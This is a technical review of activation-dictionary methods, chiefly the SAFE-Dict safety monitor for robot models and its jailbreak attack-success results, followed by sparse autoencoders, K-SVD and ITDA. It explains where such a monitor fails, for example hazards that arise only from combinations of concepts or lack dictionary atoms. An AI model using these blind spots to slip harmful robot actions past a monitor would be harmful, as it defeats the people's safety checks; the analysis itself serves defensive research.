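Wen and colleagues set the absolute-value penalty to 0.01 and the squared penalty to 0.0005. Their formula has no factors of ½, so these correspond to λ₁ = 0.005 and λ₂ = 0.0005 here. For perpendicular atoms, the coefficient of gasoline is (1 − 0.005)/1.0005 = 0.99, and that of the stove is 0.79. With harm weights of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.79 = 1.21, so the alarm goes off. The coefficients then fall to 0.40 and 0.32, giving a new activation of (0.40, 0.32, 0, 0.3) with a score of 0.49. The arm position remains because it was in the residual.

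The general stability bound is weak at λ₂ = 0.0005. The factor 1/(2√λ₂) is 22, so a change of 0.05 in h could move the coefficient vector by 1.1, enough to switch the alarm on or off. The derivation of the bound also shows that the reconstruction Dz never moves further than h does. If the dictionary atoms are perpendicular, the coefficients also move no further than h. With two atoms whose cosine is 0.99, they can move up to ten times as far, so keeping near-synonyms out of the dictionary matters more here than the squared penalty.

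### Attack success

Wen and colleagues built one of their tests, Libero-Harm, from Libero, a collection of simulated household tasks. They changed a few words in each instruction to make the task dangerous, for example by asking the robot to put a metal mug in the microwave. The attack success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot carries out the dangerous task. Two other tests, BadRobot and RoboPAIR, use jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model obey commands it should refuse.

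| Test | Model | No defence | Strongest competitor | SAFE-Dict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-Harm | OpenVLA | 84.7 | 41.2 (safety prompt) | 7.8 |
| BadRobot | Llama-3.2-Vision | 73.8 | 63.6 (CEE) | 6.3 |
| BadRobot | Qwen2-VL | 29.5 | 7.7 (CEE) | 5.4 |
| RoboPAIR | LLaVA | 50.3 | 20.3 (CEE) | 19.5 |

CEE, which the SAFE-Dict paper spells "CCE", is apparently the method in *Concept Enhancement Engineering* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It extracts principal components from a model's activations on harmful requests, covering 32 safety concepts in seven languages, and rotates new activations towards a safe region while the model runs. CEE casts doubt on Wen and colleagues' claim that SAFE-Dict is, to their knowledge, the first concept-based safety method of this type for robots.

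On RoboPAIR, SAFE-Dict and CEE are nearly tied on attack success but differ more clearly in the syntactic validity of the generated commands. With SAFE-Dict, 73.5 per cent of commands were valid, compared with 53.2 per cent with CEE and 66.0 per cent without any defence. SAFE-Dict's average running time was slightly lower than the undefended model's (312 seconds against 328). The decomposition can only add computation, so something else must have shortened the runs, and we can't tell from this comparison how much time the decomposition adds.

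An attack success rate can be low because the monitor detected the danger or because the edit made the robot clumsy. For example, a robot that drops the gasoline can on the way to the stove counts as safe. To interpret the rates, readers also need to know how well the robot still performs tasks it should complete.

### An impossible success rate

Wen and colleagues use *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 161 simulated household scenarios containing 388 risks. The robot must finish a task and also take precautions at the right time, such as turning the stove off after cooking. The success rate counts all finished tasks, while the safe success rate counts only those in which the robot also met every safety condition that came into play.

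| Qwen2.5-VL on IS-Bench | Success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder about hazards (the "default") | 66.5 | 27.3 |
| Detailed safety prompt, according to Lu and colleagues | 49.1 | 29.8 |
| Detailed safety prompt, according to Wen and colleagues | 29.8 | 67.9 |
| SAFE-Dict | 59.2 | 72.5 |

The last two rows are impossible. The figures for the safety prompt match those of Lu and colleagues for the 72-billion-parameter model but are shifted by one column, so 29.8 is actually the safe success rate and 67.9 is the share of safety conditions met. The error exaggerates the sharp drop in task success that Wen and colleagues attribute to safety prompts.

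SAFE-Dict's figures may have shifted in the same way. If so, 59.2 is its safe success rate, more than twice the default's, and its overall success rate is missing. The published numbers aren't enough to tell whether this happened. The same impossible order appears throughout the paper's ablations, so their "success" figures are at most useful for comparing settings.

### Checking the labels

If SAFE-Dict works because its labels are right, it should get worse when the harm weights no longer match the concepts. Wen and colleagues varied the weights while leaving the dictionary unchanged:

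| Harm weights | Attack success, Libero-Harm | Success, IS-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned by Qwen-3 | 7.8 | 59.2 |
| Rounded to 0 or 1 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| Equal for all harmful concepts | 9.6 | 57.8 |
| Shuffled among harmful concepts | 13.1 | 54.9 |
| Equal for all concepts, harmful or not | 8.4 | 52.1 |

With shuffled weights, SAFE-Dict still achieves 93 per cent of its reduction in attack success. Weighting all concepts equally, so that "towel" counts as much as "gasoline", keeps attack success almost as low as the original weights do, but lowers success on IS-Bench by 7 points. The labels seem to help SAFE-Dict avoid interfering with harmless behaviour, but the low attack success rate barely depends on them.

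It is similarly unclear why SAFE-Dict needs to weaken so few concepts. On BadRobot, weakening only the top-ranked concept lowered the attack success rate from 73.8 to 8.2 per cent, while weakening eight lowered it to 6.0 per cent. One atom may capture most of the danger, or any sizeable edit to h may be enough to make an attack fail.

Two other checks test individual labels. In a suppression test, Wen and colleagues kept the usual alarm and weakened only the coefficient of one concept. They compared tasks in which that concept was dangerous with similar tasks in which it was absent or harmless. In a retrieval test, they decomposed the activations of new episodes, picked the ten with the largest absolute coefficient for a concept, and had two authors judge how many involved it. They repeated the retrieval with random directions and shuffled labels.

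| Concept | Fall in unsafe actions | Fall in success on harmless tasks | Retrieval precision | Random direction | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gasoline | 63.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Towel | – | – | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Knife | 56.8 | 1.4 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Tray | – | – | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Bleach bottle | 58.9 | 1.3 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Cup | – | – | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
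| Child | – | – | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Scissors | 49.7 | 1.0 | – | – | – |
| Average | 57.2 | 1.4 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The retrieval test is the best evidence in the paper that the atoms have something to do with their names. It goes beyond anything reported for PaCE, and the gap between 0.88 and 0.26 is too large to explain by generous judging alone. But it examines only the highest coefficients. An atom could pass and still miss most gasoline episodes, or have a coefficient well above zero in thousands of episodes without gasoline. (Ten episodes can only give a precision in steps of 0.1, so a value like 0.87 must average several retrievals, which the paper doesn't describe.)

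The suppression test shows that editing along these atoms changes behaviour, which bears on the condition that the network uses the direction. It is weaker evidence that the effect is specific to the labelled concept. On harmless tasks the edit happens only if the alarm goes off, so the small loss of 1.4 points may simply mean that no edit was made. The test also lacks a control that weakens "scissors" on the gasoline tasks. If that prevented as many unsafe actions as weakening "gasoline" did, the effect would not depend on the atom's label.

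Wen and colleagues also rebuilt the dictionary from sentences with different templates. Attack success on Libero-Harm was 8.1 per cent with one set of templates and 8.7 with another, close to SAFE-Dict's usual 7.8. But success on IS-Bench was 75.6 and 74.9 per cent, far above the usual 59.2 and also above the undefended model's 66.5. The paper describes the setup as the same and doesn't explain the difference.

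### What the first principal component finds

Each stimulus is meant to activate one concept, but a sentence such as "Pick up the ceramic bowl from the kitchen counter" also involves ceramic, a kitchen, a counter and picking something up. Qwen-3 is prompted to include varied settings and realistic nearby objects. This variety helps because a concept that occurs in only a few of the 40 sentences has little influence on what they have in common, but it doesn't remove the influence of concepts that regularly accompany the target. Ten of the twelve published sentences for "gasoline" mention a can or a container, so the atom for gasoline may partly represent cans.

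Principal component analysis can also miss the concept, because a concept present in every stimulus hardly varies. As with PaCE, it is unclear whether the analysis subtracts the mean, and either choice can cause errors.

In a simplified example, a layer has four neurons. Every robot instruction sets the first neuron to 5. "Bowl" adds 1 to the second, and "gasoline" adds 1 to the third. The fourth is +2 for half of the sentences and −2 for the other half, depending on the setting. The bowl stimuli have the activations (5, 1, 0, 2) and (5, 1, 0, −2).

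If the analysis subtracts their mean, (5, 1, 0, 0), only the setting is left, so the atom for "bowl" is (0, 0, 0, 1), the same as the atom for "gasoline". If the analysis keeps the mean, the first component consists mostly of what all instructions share. The atom for "bowl" is then (0.98, 0.20, 0, 0), which has a cosine of only 0.20 with the true bowl direction and 0.96 with the "gasoline" atom.

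The joint fit can partly make up for this, because it separates bowls from gasoline by the small differences between their atoms. But if an instruction mentions neither, its shared part, (5, 0, 0, 0), has no atom of its own, so the fit assigns a coefficient of about 2.5 to both "bowl" and "gasoline". With a harm weight of 0.9 for gasoline, the score is 2.25, which sets off the alarm even though there is no gasoline.

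Subtracting the average over the stimuli of many concepts would remove the 5 and keep nearly all of the 1. The first component would then be the bowl direction, if the setting moved the fourth neuron by less than 1. PaCE does something similar by subtracting activations for other words. Yang and colleagues describe the same approach for control vectors in general, applying the analysis to differences between paired samples.

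SAFE-Dict's actual atoms can't be as bad as the worst case in this example. If all concepts had the same atom, retrieval would work as well with shuffled labels as with the correct ones, and it doesn't. The atoms must therefore carry some information specific to each concept. It is unclear how much of each atom consists of what all robot instructions share. The published similarity figures don't help, because the table that should compare atoms for different concepts has no values.

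Wen and colleagues support their atoms with an identifiability theorem. Under the theorem, the sine of the angle between an atom and the concept's true direction is, with high probability, at most a constant times √((log d)/n), where d is the number of values in an activation vector and n is the number of stimuli for that concept. For OpenVLA, d is 4,096. With 40 stimuli, the square root is 0.46, so even if the unstated constant were 1, the theorem would allow an error of 27 degrees. In an earlier example, an error of 16 degrees gave an absent apple a coefficient of −0.29.

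More stimuli shrink the bound, but the theorem assumes the difficult part. It requires the matrix of average products E[hhᵀ] for a concept's stimuli to have the form

λaaᵀ + noise

where a is the true direction and λ its strength, with the concept dominating the noise. The proof then shows that a finite sample comes close to the leading direction of this matrix. In the four-neuron example, the leading direction is the wrong one. The atom for "bowl" would still have a cosine of 0.20 with the bowl direction after a million sentences.

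The theorem extends to the whole dictionary if the true directions overlap little. Wen and colleagues say their results depend on the number of concepts rather than the dimension d, although d appears in the bound.

### 128 atoms in 4,096 dimensions

SpLiCE and PaCE need a penalty because their dictionaries are overcomplete. SAFE-Dict has only 128 atoms in thousands of dimensions, so ordinary least squares already has a unique solution unless some atom is a weighted sum of others. When the solution is unique, "cherry" cannot exactly replace a combination of "red" and "apple", although it could in the two-dimensional example. If h were exactly a weighted sum of these atoms, least squares would return the correct coefficients, however many concepts were active.

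The main difficulty is coverage, because the dictionary is small. Its atoms span at most 128 of OpenVLA's 4,096 dimensions, and an activation pointing in a random direction would have about 3 per cent of its squared length in that space. Real activations concentrate in fewer directions, so the true share is probably larger, but Wen and colleagues do not report the reconstruction error. They do acknowledge that the method may miss hazards nobody anticipated, because the dictionary has no atoms for them.

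The penalty can still remove small coefficients caused by noise, but at the default setting it removes few of them. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/64, or 0.016, which is three times λ₁. If h has length 1, roughly three quarters of the unrelated atoms would get a nonzero coefficient, and the share is higher for a longer h.

According to the ablations, the absolute-value penalty nevertheless makes a great difference:

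| Absolute-value penalty | Attack success, BadRobot | Success, IS-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 60.0 | 65.0 |
| 0.001 | 18.0 | 62.0 |
| 0.01 (default) | 6.0 | 59.2 |
| 0.1 | 12.0 | 52.0 |

This is surprising, because raising the penalty can't increase the sum of absolute coefficients. Unless the remaining weight moves to harmful concepts, the score falls and the alarm goes off less often, which should let more attacks through. Wen and colleagues attribute the improvement to sharper separation of concepts. That could be right if a small penalty spreads each hazard over many atoms, so that weakening the top eight leaves most of the hazard in place.

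The last row is harder to explain. A heavy penalty shrinks the coefficients, and because the residual is added back unchanged, the edit shrinks too. The robot should therefore behave more like the undefended one and succeed more often, but its success falls to 52.0. An earlier version of the paper may explain this. In its main text, SAFE-Dict reduces all harmful coefficients and rebuilds the activation from the atoms without the residual, so a heavy penalty would discard much of h and impair the robot. The revised version describes the eight-concept edit with the residual, but its default results are identical to the earlier ones (7.8, 59.2 and 72.5), so it is unclear which procedure produced them.

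The squared penalty hardly matters by comparison. Without it (the lasso), attack success on BadRobot was 5.8 per cent, slightly better than the default's 6.0, and success on IS-Bench was 58.0 instead of 59.2. Results got noticeably worse only at ten or more times the default value. The smallest dictionary tested, with 32 concepts, reduced attack success on BadRobot to 10.8 per cent. Doubling the dictionary from the default 128 concepts to 256 lowered attack success only from 6.0 to 5.7.

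### Gasoline and a stove

Wen and colleagues argue that robots suit this approach because physics limits what they can do, so only a few concepts are dangerous. Yang and colleagues argue instead that a complete dictionary is especially hard to build for robots, noting that an instruction to heat something in a microwave can be harmless or malicious. The list of dangerous objects in a kitchen may well be short, but many hazards come from combinations, and 128 concepts form 8,128 pairs. According to its description, Libero-Harm includes many objects and actions that look harmless on their own but become unsafe together.

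SAFE-Dict scores each concept separately and adds the results. In the invented example, gasoline on a lit stove scored 1.21. An instruction to put the gasoline can in the trunk of a car scores 0.90 from gasoline alone, so it sets off the alarm too. Lowering the weight on the gasoline concept to 0.7 fixes this case. Gasoline alone then scores 0.70, the stove alone 0.32, and both together 1.01, so only the combination crosses the threshold.

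Such a fix is not always possible. A metal mug is dangerous in a microwave but fine on a lit stove. A plastic mug is dangerous on a lit stove but fine in a microwave. Write m, p, o and t for the amounts that metal mug, plastic mug, microwave and lit stove add to the score. The alarm must go off for the two dangerous combinations and stay silent for the two safe ones:

m + o > 0.85 and p + t > 0.85

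m + t ≤ 0.85 and p + o ≤ 0.85

Adding the first pair of inequalities gives m + p + o + t > 1.7, while adding the second gives m + p + o + t ≤ 1.7. No weights satisfy both, whatever the threshold, so any additive score gets at least one of the four cases wrong, even if every coefficient is perfect.

Adding atoms for combinations would avoid this, and the revised prompt for mining concepts already allows phrases such as "metal mug" and "lit stove". But an atom for "metal mug in a microwave" would probably overlap with the atoms for its parts, which is how "cherry" replaced "red" and "apple". The score could instead include products of coefficients, with a harm weight for each dangerous pair, but somebody would have to supply weights for thousands of pairs.

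Products would not help where the danger depends on what the robot does with the objects. One of the published stimuli for "gasoline" is "Move the gasoline can away from the heater for safety." Apart from the direction of movement, it has the same concepts as an instruction to put the can next to the heater. If it sets off the alarm, SAFE-Dict weakens the concepts the robot needs in order to remove the danger. Many IS-Bench tasks have the same problem, because about three quarters of the risks call for a precaution, such as switching off the stove, after a risky step.

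The second theorem in the paper addresses whether the safety decision generalises to new instructions and environments. It bounds the expected error:

test error ≤ ideal error + Lε + O(√(M/n))

Here ε bounds the expected distance between the estimated and true coefficients, L limits how fast the correct safety decision can change with the coefficients, M is the number of concepts, and n is the number of samples used to build the dictionary. With 128 concepts and 40 stimuli per concept, the square root is 0.16, again before multiplying by an unknown constant.

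The main questions depend on the bound's other terms. The ideal error includes mistakes that the additive score makes even with perfect coefficients. On the four mug cases, these mistakes amount to at least 25 per cent if the cases are equally common. The theorem does not limit ε, which grows with every missing concept and wrongly estimated direction. It also assumes that the correct decision depends only on the concepts and changes gradually with them, whereas a decision between "safe" and "unsafe" jumps at some point. The n samples are stimuli without safety labels, so they help to estimate the atoms but contain no information about which new situations are dangerous.

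### False alarms

Wen and colleagues do not report how often the alarm goes off when there is no hazard. The closest evidence is the suppression test, which found an average loss of 1.4 points on harmless tasks. The false-alarm rate could be much higher than that, because a false alarm need not make a task fail. The test also changed only one concept, while the usual edit changes up to eight. IS-Bench can't be used to measure the rate either, because its scenarios contain hazards by design.

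A false-alarm rate that is low per reading may still be too high for a monitor that runs continuously. If a task takes 200 readings, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, 18 per cent of harmless tasks would have at least one. Consecutive readings are similar, so in practice false alarms would cluster and affect fewer tasks, but how many would have to be measured.

The score also accumulates small errors, because it adds absolute values, which can't cancel. Suppose 40 of the 128 concepts are on the harmful list, with an average weight of 0.5, and none of them is present. Chance overlaps alone produce a score of about 0.16 if h has length 1, which is below the alarm threshold of 0.85, but about 2.4 if h has length 10, which sets off the alarm.

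The paper doesn't give the length of h. Its algorithm can optionally subtract a running mean from h and divide by a running standard deviation. If it does this for each entry separately, an activation of 4,096 numbers has a typical length of 64, and chance overlaps would produce a score of about 16. The threshold of 0.85 is therefore meaningful only for the model and scaling on which Wen and colleagues tuned it, using the same benchmarks as for their main results. A robot with a different model would need a new threshold and a set of harmless tasks on which to check it.

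## Learning the dictionary from activations

SpLiCE, PaCE and SAFE-Dict all start from a list of words, so they have no atoms for concepts missing from that list. Dictionary learning instead starts from a large collection of activations and searches for atoms that can be combined, a few at a time, to reproduce each activation. These atoms have no names, so somebody has to work out afterwards what each one represents.

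### Alternating minimisation and K-SVD

Put n activations side by side as the columns of a matrix H, and their coefficients as the columns of a matrix Z. The task is to find the D and Z that minimise

‖H − DZ‖²

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all entries, every atom has length 1, and every column of Z has at most k nonzero entries. The limit k is essential. Without it, any d independent atoms reproduce every activation exactly, and the fit gives no reason to prefer one dictionary to another.

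Finding the best D and Z together is NP-hard, but finding either one is easier when the other is fixed. With D fixed, finding Z is a separate sparse regression for each activation. With Z fixed, finding D is a least-squares problem. Alternating minimisation starts from a guessed dictionary and repeats these two steps until the error stops falling. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) notes that the convergence guarantees for such algorithms rest on strong assumptions that typically do not hold in practice.

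The best-known algorithm of this kind is K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006. After the sparse regressions, it improves the atoms one at a time:

1. Collect the activations that have a nonzero coefficient on the atom.
2. Subtract the contributions of all the other atoms from them.
3. Replace the atom with the direction that best fits the remainders. This is the first left singular vector of the matrix whose columns are the remainders.
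4. Replace the atom's coefficients with the dot products of the remainders and the new atom.

Suppose an atom points along (1, 0) and two activations use it. After step 2, their remainders are (0.8, 0.6) and (1.6, 1.2). The old atom fits them with coefficients of 0.8 and 1.6, leaving a total squared error of 1.8. The update turns the atom to (0.8, 0.6) and changes the coefficients to 1 and 2, which reduces the error to zero. Stanford AI Lab describes K-SVD as a generalisation of k-means clustering in which each sample belongs to several clusters.

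### Sparse autoencoders

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied dictionary learning to a language model using a sparse autoencoder instead of K-SVD or related algorithms. Stanford AI Lab quotes their two reasons: a sparse autoencoder could handle very large datasets, and they worried that the older algorithms might be "too strong", meaning they could recover features from the activations that the model itself cannot access.

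A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix W and adds a vector b, which gives one number aⱼ per atom, and a simple rule turns these numbers into coefficients. The decoder then computes the reconstruction:

a = Wh + b

ĥ = Dz + c

The columns of D are the atoms, and c is a constant vector. Gradient descent adjusts W, b, D and c together over millions of activations to make ĥ close to h while keeping z sparse. The main variants differ in the rule that turns a into z:

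| Variant | Coefficient zⱼ | What makes z sparse |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, aⱼ) | A penalty λ₁ Σⱼ zⱼ during training |
| TopK | aⱼ if it is among the k largest, otherwise 0 | The choice of k |
| JumpReLU | aⱼ if it exceeds a learned threshold θⱼ, otherwise 0 | A penalty on the number of nonzero coefficients |

With the ReLU variant, training could reduce the penalty without making z any sparser, by lengthening the atoms and shrinking the coefficients. Bricken and colleagues therefore fixed the length of every atom at 1. The penalty still makes the nonzero coefficients too small, as it does in the lasso. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this because neither penalises the size of a coefficient.

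The 2023 results concerned small models. In 2024, Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained them on GPT-4 (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). Training autoencoders for large models takes considerable compute. Even for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, the largest autoencoders have almost 5 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model itself (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025, *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*). At the time, openly available autoencoders covered models of up to 27 billion parameters.

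### What a single encoder pass cannot separate

Once trained, the encoder computes all the coefficients with one matrix multiplication. In the tests of PaCE's successor, this was about 45 times as fast as solving the elastic net. However, the encoder's coefficients can differ from the best sparse code for the same dictionary. This difference is called the amortisation gap, because training the encoder spreads the computation for optimisation over all later activations.

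A small example shows how the gap arises. A layer has two neurons and three atoms: gasoline (1, 0), diesel (0.8, 0.6) and kerosene (0.8, −0.6). Each activation contains exactly one of these atoms, in any amount. Matching pursuit limited to one atom always finds the right one, because each atom has a dot product of 1 with itself and at most 0.8 with the others.

A ReLU encoder can't do this. It returns the correct amount of gasoline for every amount only if its first weight is 1 and its bias is 0. Let w be its second weight. To output zero on one unit of diesel, the encoder needs 0.8 + 0.6w to be zero or less, so w must be at most −4/3. To output zero on one unit of kerosene, it needs 0.8 − 0.6w to be zero or less, so w must be at least 4/3, and no w satisfies both. For example, with the weights (1, −4/3) that a probe used earlier to separate gasoline from diesel, the encoder outputs 1.6 units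 of gasoline for one unit of pure kerosene.

A bias helps only if the amounts are fixed. With weights (5, 0) and a bias of −4, the encoder correctly returns 1 for one unit of gasoline and 0 for one unit of either of the other fuels. But it wrongly returns 0 for half a unit of gasoline and 1 for 1.25 units of diesel.

TopK with k = 1 passes this test because it compares the atoms with one another and keeps only the largest value. It fails once several concepts can be active together. When gasoline is present and the encoder detects it, all three variants return a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant. For this to equal the amount of gasoline in every mixture, the weight vector must have a dot product of 1 with the gasoline atom and 0 with every atom that can accompany it. In an overcomplete dictionary, the other atoms normally span the whole space, so only the zero vector is perpendicular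 to all of them. If every pair of concepts can occur together in varying amounts, the encoder must therefore give some mixtures the wrong coefficients. When the coherence is below one third, a solver can still get every mixture of two concepts right, because the coherence bound guarantees recovery of two active atoms.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an autoencoder with a linear-nonlinear encoder has an amortisation gap even in a setting where, according to compressed sensing theory, the true codes are recoverable.

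The argument above shows that errors exist but doesn't establish their size. Each error may be small if the atoms are nearly perpendicular. A weak encoder also has some merit. The network's later layers process h through weighted sums and simple nonlinearities, so a concept that only an elaborate solver can extract may play no part in what the network does next. This was Bricken and colleagues' concern about "too strong" methods. It bears on whether the network uses a concept, not whether its coefficient is accurate. To get accurate coefficients, one can keep the learned dictionary and replace the encoder with a solver.

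### Unused atoms and shrunken coefficients

Many atoms of a trained autoencoder may never receive a nonzero coefficient. The ReLU function is flat for negative inputs, so if aⱼ is negative on every activation, the gradient for atom j's encoder weights is zero and the atom stays unused. The absolute-value penalty makes this more likely because it pushes every positive coefficient towards zero.

In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) argue that the deeper cause is the lasso's instability when atoms overlap. In the earlier example of two atoms with a cosine of 0.999, the lasso's coefficients moved 28 times as far as h did. A ReLU encoder could reproduce that change only if its matrix W stretched some vectors by a factor of at least 28. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that gradient descent keeps the weights too small for this, and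 that the network stops using one of the atoms instead.

Their remedy is an autoencoder trained with an adaptive elastic net, which minimises the average of

½‖h − ĥ‖² + λ₁ Σⱼ wⱼ|zⱼ| + λ₂ Σⱼ zⱼ²

The squared term is meant to remove the jumps. The elastic net's stability bound applies here too, but Chaudhry and colleagues set λ₂ to 0.0001 (0.0002 in the earlier notation) in their largest experiment. At that value, the bound lets the ideal coefficients move up to 35 times as far as the activation, which would still allow the jump in the example.

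The weights wⱼ are meant to reduce shrinkage. During training, the method keeps a running average of each atom's coefficient over all tokens, including those where it is zero. It also averages this figure over the most active 5 per cent of atoms. With the settings used for the largest model, the weight is

wⱼ = √(average of the most active atoms / average of atom j)

limited to between 0.01 and 10. Training starts with equal weights and brings in the adaptive ones after 4,000 steps, so that an atom with a poor start is not penalised at once.

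An atom whose average is a hundredth of the reference gets a weight of 10. A concept that is strong whenever it occurs can still have such a low average if it is rare. The formula therefore shrinks the coefficients of rare concepts most, which is a drawback for a monitor that looks for rare hazards. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the fuller use of the dictionary to heavier penalties on the most active atoms, but their formula gives those atoms lighter penalties, so the improvement they measured needs another explanation.

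The method was compared with TopK at similar numbers of active atoms. The synthetic test used 1,024 strongly overlapping atoms in 256 dimensions. The language model tests used a dictionary of 4,096 atoms for Pythia 70M and one of 131,072 for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test | Active atoms | Unused, TopK | Unused, adaptive | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | about 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.470 | 0.507 |
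| Synthetic | about 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 0.547 | 0.665 |
| Pythia 70M | about 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia 70M | about 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Pythia 70M | about 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

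The adaptive method leaves fewer atoms unused in every row but one, but it reconstructs the language models' activations less accurately in every case. With about 32 active atoms on Llama, it leaves 80 per cent of the variance in the residual, so its coefficients describe only a small part of what the layer contains.

The comparison favours the adaptive method in one respect, because Chaudhry and colleagues trained the TopK autoencoders without the usual extra loss term that gives unused atoms a gradient. They left it out to see how each method does without such aids. TopK also has no absolute-value penalty, so its unused atoms can't be a direct result of the lasso's instability. The comparison with simpler penalties on Pythia is a closer test of the theory. The absolute-value penalty alone shrank the reconstruction by about 25 per cent with 22 active atoms. Adding only the squared term left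 more than 200 atoms active, and adding only the adaptive weights often made training collapse. The combination worked better than its parts, but with about 128 active atoms its reconstructions were still 12 per cent too small, against 5 per cent for TopK.

For reading coefficients, the overlap between atoms matters more than the number in use. On Llama, the TopK dictionaries contained at least one pair of practically identical atoms, like "knife" and "blade". The adaptive method's closest pair had a cosine of 0.585 with 32 active atoms, but 0.989 with 128. A second measure is the 90th percentile of the atoms' cosines with their nearest neighbours. With about 32 active atoms, the adaptive method lowered it from 0.313 to 0.143 on Llama but raised it from 0.329 to 0.628 on Pythia. Chaudhry and colleagues mark the lower value as better on Llama and the higher value as better on Pythia, although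 lower is better for sparse regression on both models.

They did not test whether people can interpret the atoms. Their metrics for the synthetic test also do not include how close the learned atoms came to the true ones, which only a synthetic test can measure.

### K-SVD at language-model scale

Valentin and colleagues returned to K-SVD to find out whether the simple encoder makes autoencoders worse. Their version, DB-KSVD, computes the coefficients with matching pursuit, which works like orthogonal matching pursuit but does not refit the earlier coefficients after picking a new atom. They sped up both halves of the algorithm:

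- Before the pursuit starts, they compute the dot products of all atoms with one another and with all activations. Subtracting an atom from the residual then only requires subtracting a stored column from the list of dot products.
- Many processors update different atoms at the same time, each working from a recent copy of the dictionary.
- For each atom, an iterative method finds only the leading direction of the remainders, where a full decomposition would compute all of them.
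- Each round uses a batch of 65,536 activations, so the whole dataset need not fit in memory.

DB-KSVD learned a dictionary of 4,096 atoms, with 20 active at a time, from 2.6 million activations of Gemma 2 2B in about 8 minutes. Valentin and colleagues estimate that a basic K-SVD implementation would need more than 30 days.

These changes also weaken the speed argument for using an encoder. An activation of this model has 2,304 numbers, so computing its dot products with 4,096 atoms takes 9.4 million multiplications, as many as one encoder pass. Twenty steps of matching pursuit add only about 80,000 more. Valentin and colleagues report less than a millisecond per activation on large machines that process many activations together. Memory is the obstacle for larger dictionaries. The table of dot products between atoms has 17 million entries here, but would have 17 billion for the 131,072 atoms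 of the Llama experiment.

Valentin and colleagues evaluated the dictionaries on SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. They used six of its measures, including how well the language model still predicts text from the reconstructed activations, how well a few coefficients detect known concepts, and whether a language model can describe what activates an atom. On Gemma 2 2B with 4,096 atoms, DB-KSVD beat the ReLU autoencoder on every measure except the automatic descriptions and one setting of the detection test. It was also generally competitive with newer autoencoders, except on the descriptions.

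The results were similar for DINOv2-B, an image model. With 32 active atoms, DB-KSVD explained 0.817 of the variance and the autoencoder 0.794. The scores for automatic descriptions were nearly equal (0.802 and 0.797). When a classifier could use only one coefficient to detect a concept, the autoencoder was more accurate (0.932 against 0.893).

Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different algorithms get similar scores because both are close to the theoretical limit. They may be right, but both algorithms also assume that h is a sparse sum of fixed directions, and if that assumption is wrong, it could be limiting both scores. The result suggests that replacing the encoder with a greedy solver brings no large gain on these measures. It doesn't show that the amortisation gap is harmless, because matching pursuit is only an approximate solver.

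The weak description scores may be due to coherence, or overlap between atoms. Many of DB-KSVD's atoms had a near-duplicate in the dictionary, especially when few atoms were active at a time. Valentin and colleagues reduced the overlap by splitting the dictionary into groups of increasing size and fitting each group only to what the earlier groups left over. This improved the descriptions but made text prediction slightly worse.

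A larger dictionary also needs more data. Valentin and colleagues cite a lower bound by Jung and colleagues on the number of samples needed to identify a dictionary. The bound grows with the square of the number of atoms, and it also grows as the part of the activation that the atoms don't explain gets larger relative to the coefficients. By this bound, going from 4,096 atoms to 131,072 multiplies the minimum number of samples by 1,024. A shortage of data may partly explain why so many atoms went unused on Llama. Chaudhry and colleagues also suspect that they had too little data for the rarest concepts.

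### Stored activations as atoms

Leask and colleagues avoid most of the training with ITDA, a method that builds its dictionary from the activations themselves. It starts with some common activations, then goes through the training text token by token, decomposing each new activation by matching pursuit over the current dictionary. If the squared error exceeds a chosen threshold, ITDA rescales the activation to length 1 and adds it as a new atom. Each atom comes labeled with the prompt and token that produced it.

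ITDA reached its best performance after 1.2 million tokens, whereas the autoencoders used for comparison were trained on hundreds of millions. For GPT-2 small, building a dictionary took 8 minutes on average, compared with two to eight hours to train an autoencoder. Leask and colleagues could therefore build dictionaries for the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on a single consumer graphics card, using a million activations they had collected beforehand.

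When Leask and colleagues replaced the activations of Pythia models with reconstructions, ITDA generally preserved the models' text predictions better than ReLU autoencoders but worse than TopK autoencoders. On Gemma 2 2B, it did substantially worse than autoencoders. They judged that the same benchmarks would take too much compute on the two large Llama models, so the evidence for those models consists mainly of examples from the 70-billion-parameter one.

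The labels can be used to compare different models, because two dictionaries can contain the same prompt and token even if the activations have nothing in common. Leask and colleagues measured the similarity of two layers by the share of labels their dictionaries have in common. On copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different starting points, this measure matched layers to their counterparts with 0.89 accuracy, compared with 0.61 for linear CKA, a standard measure of similarity between activations.

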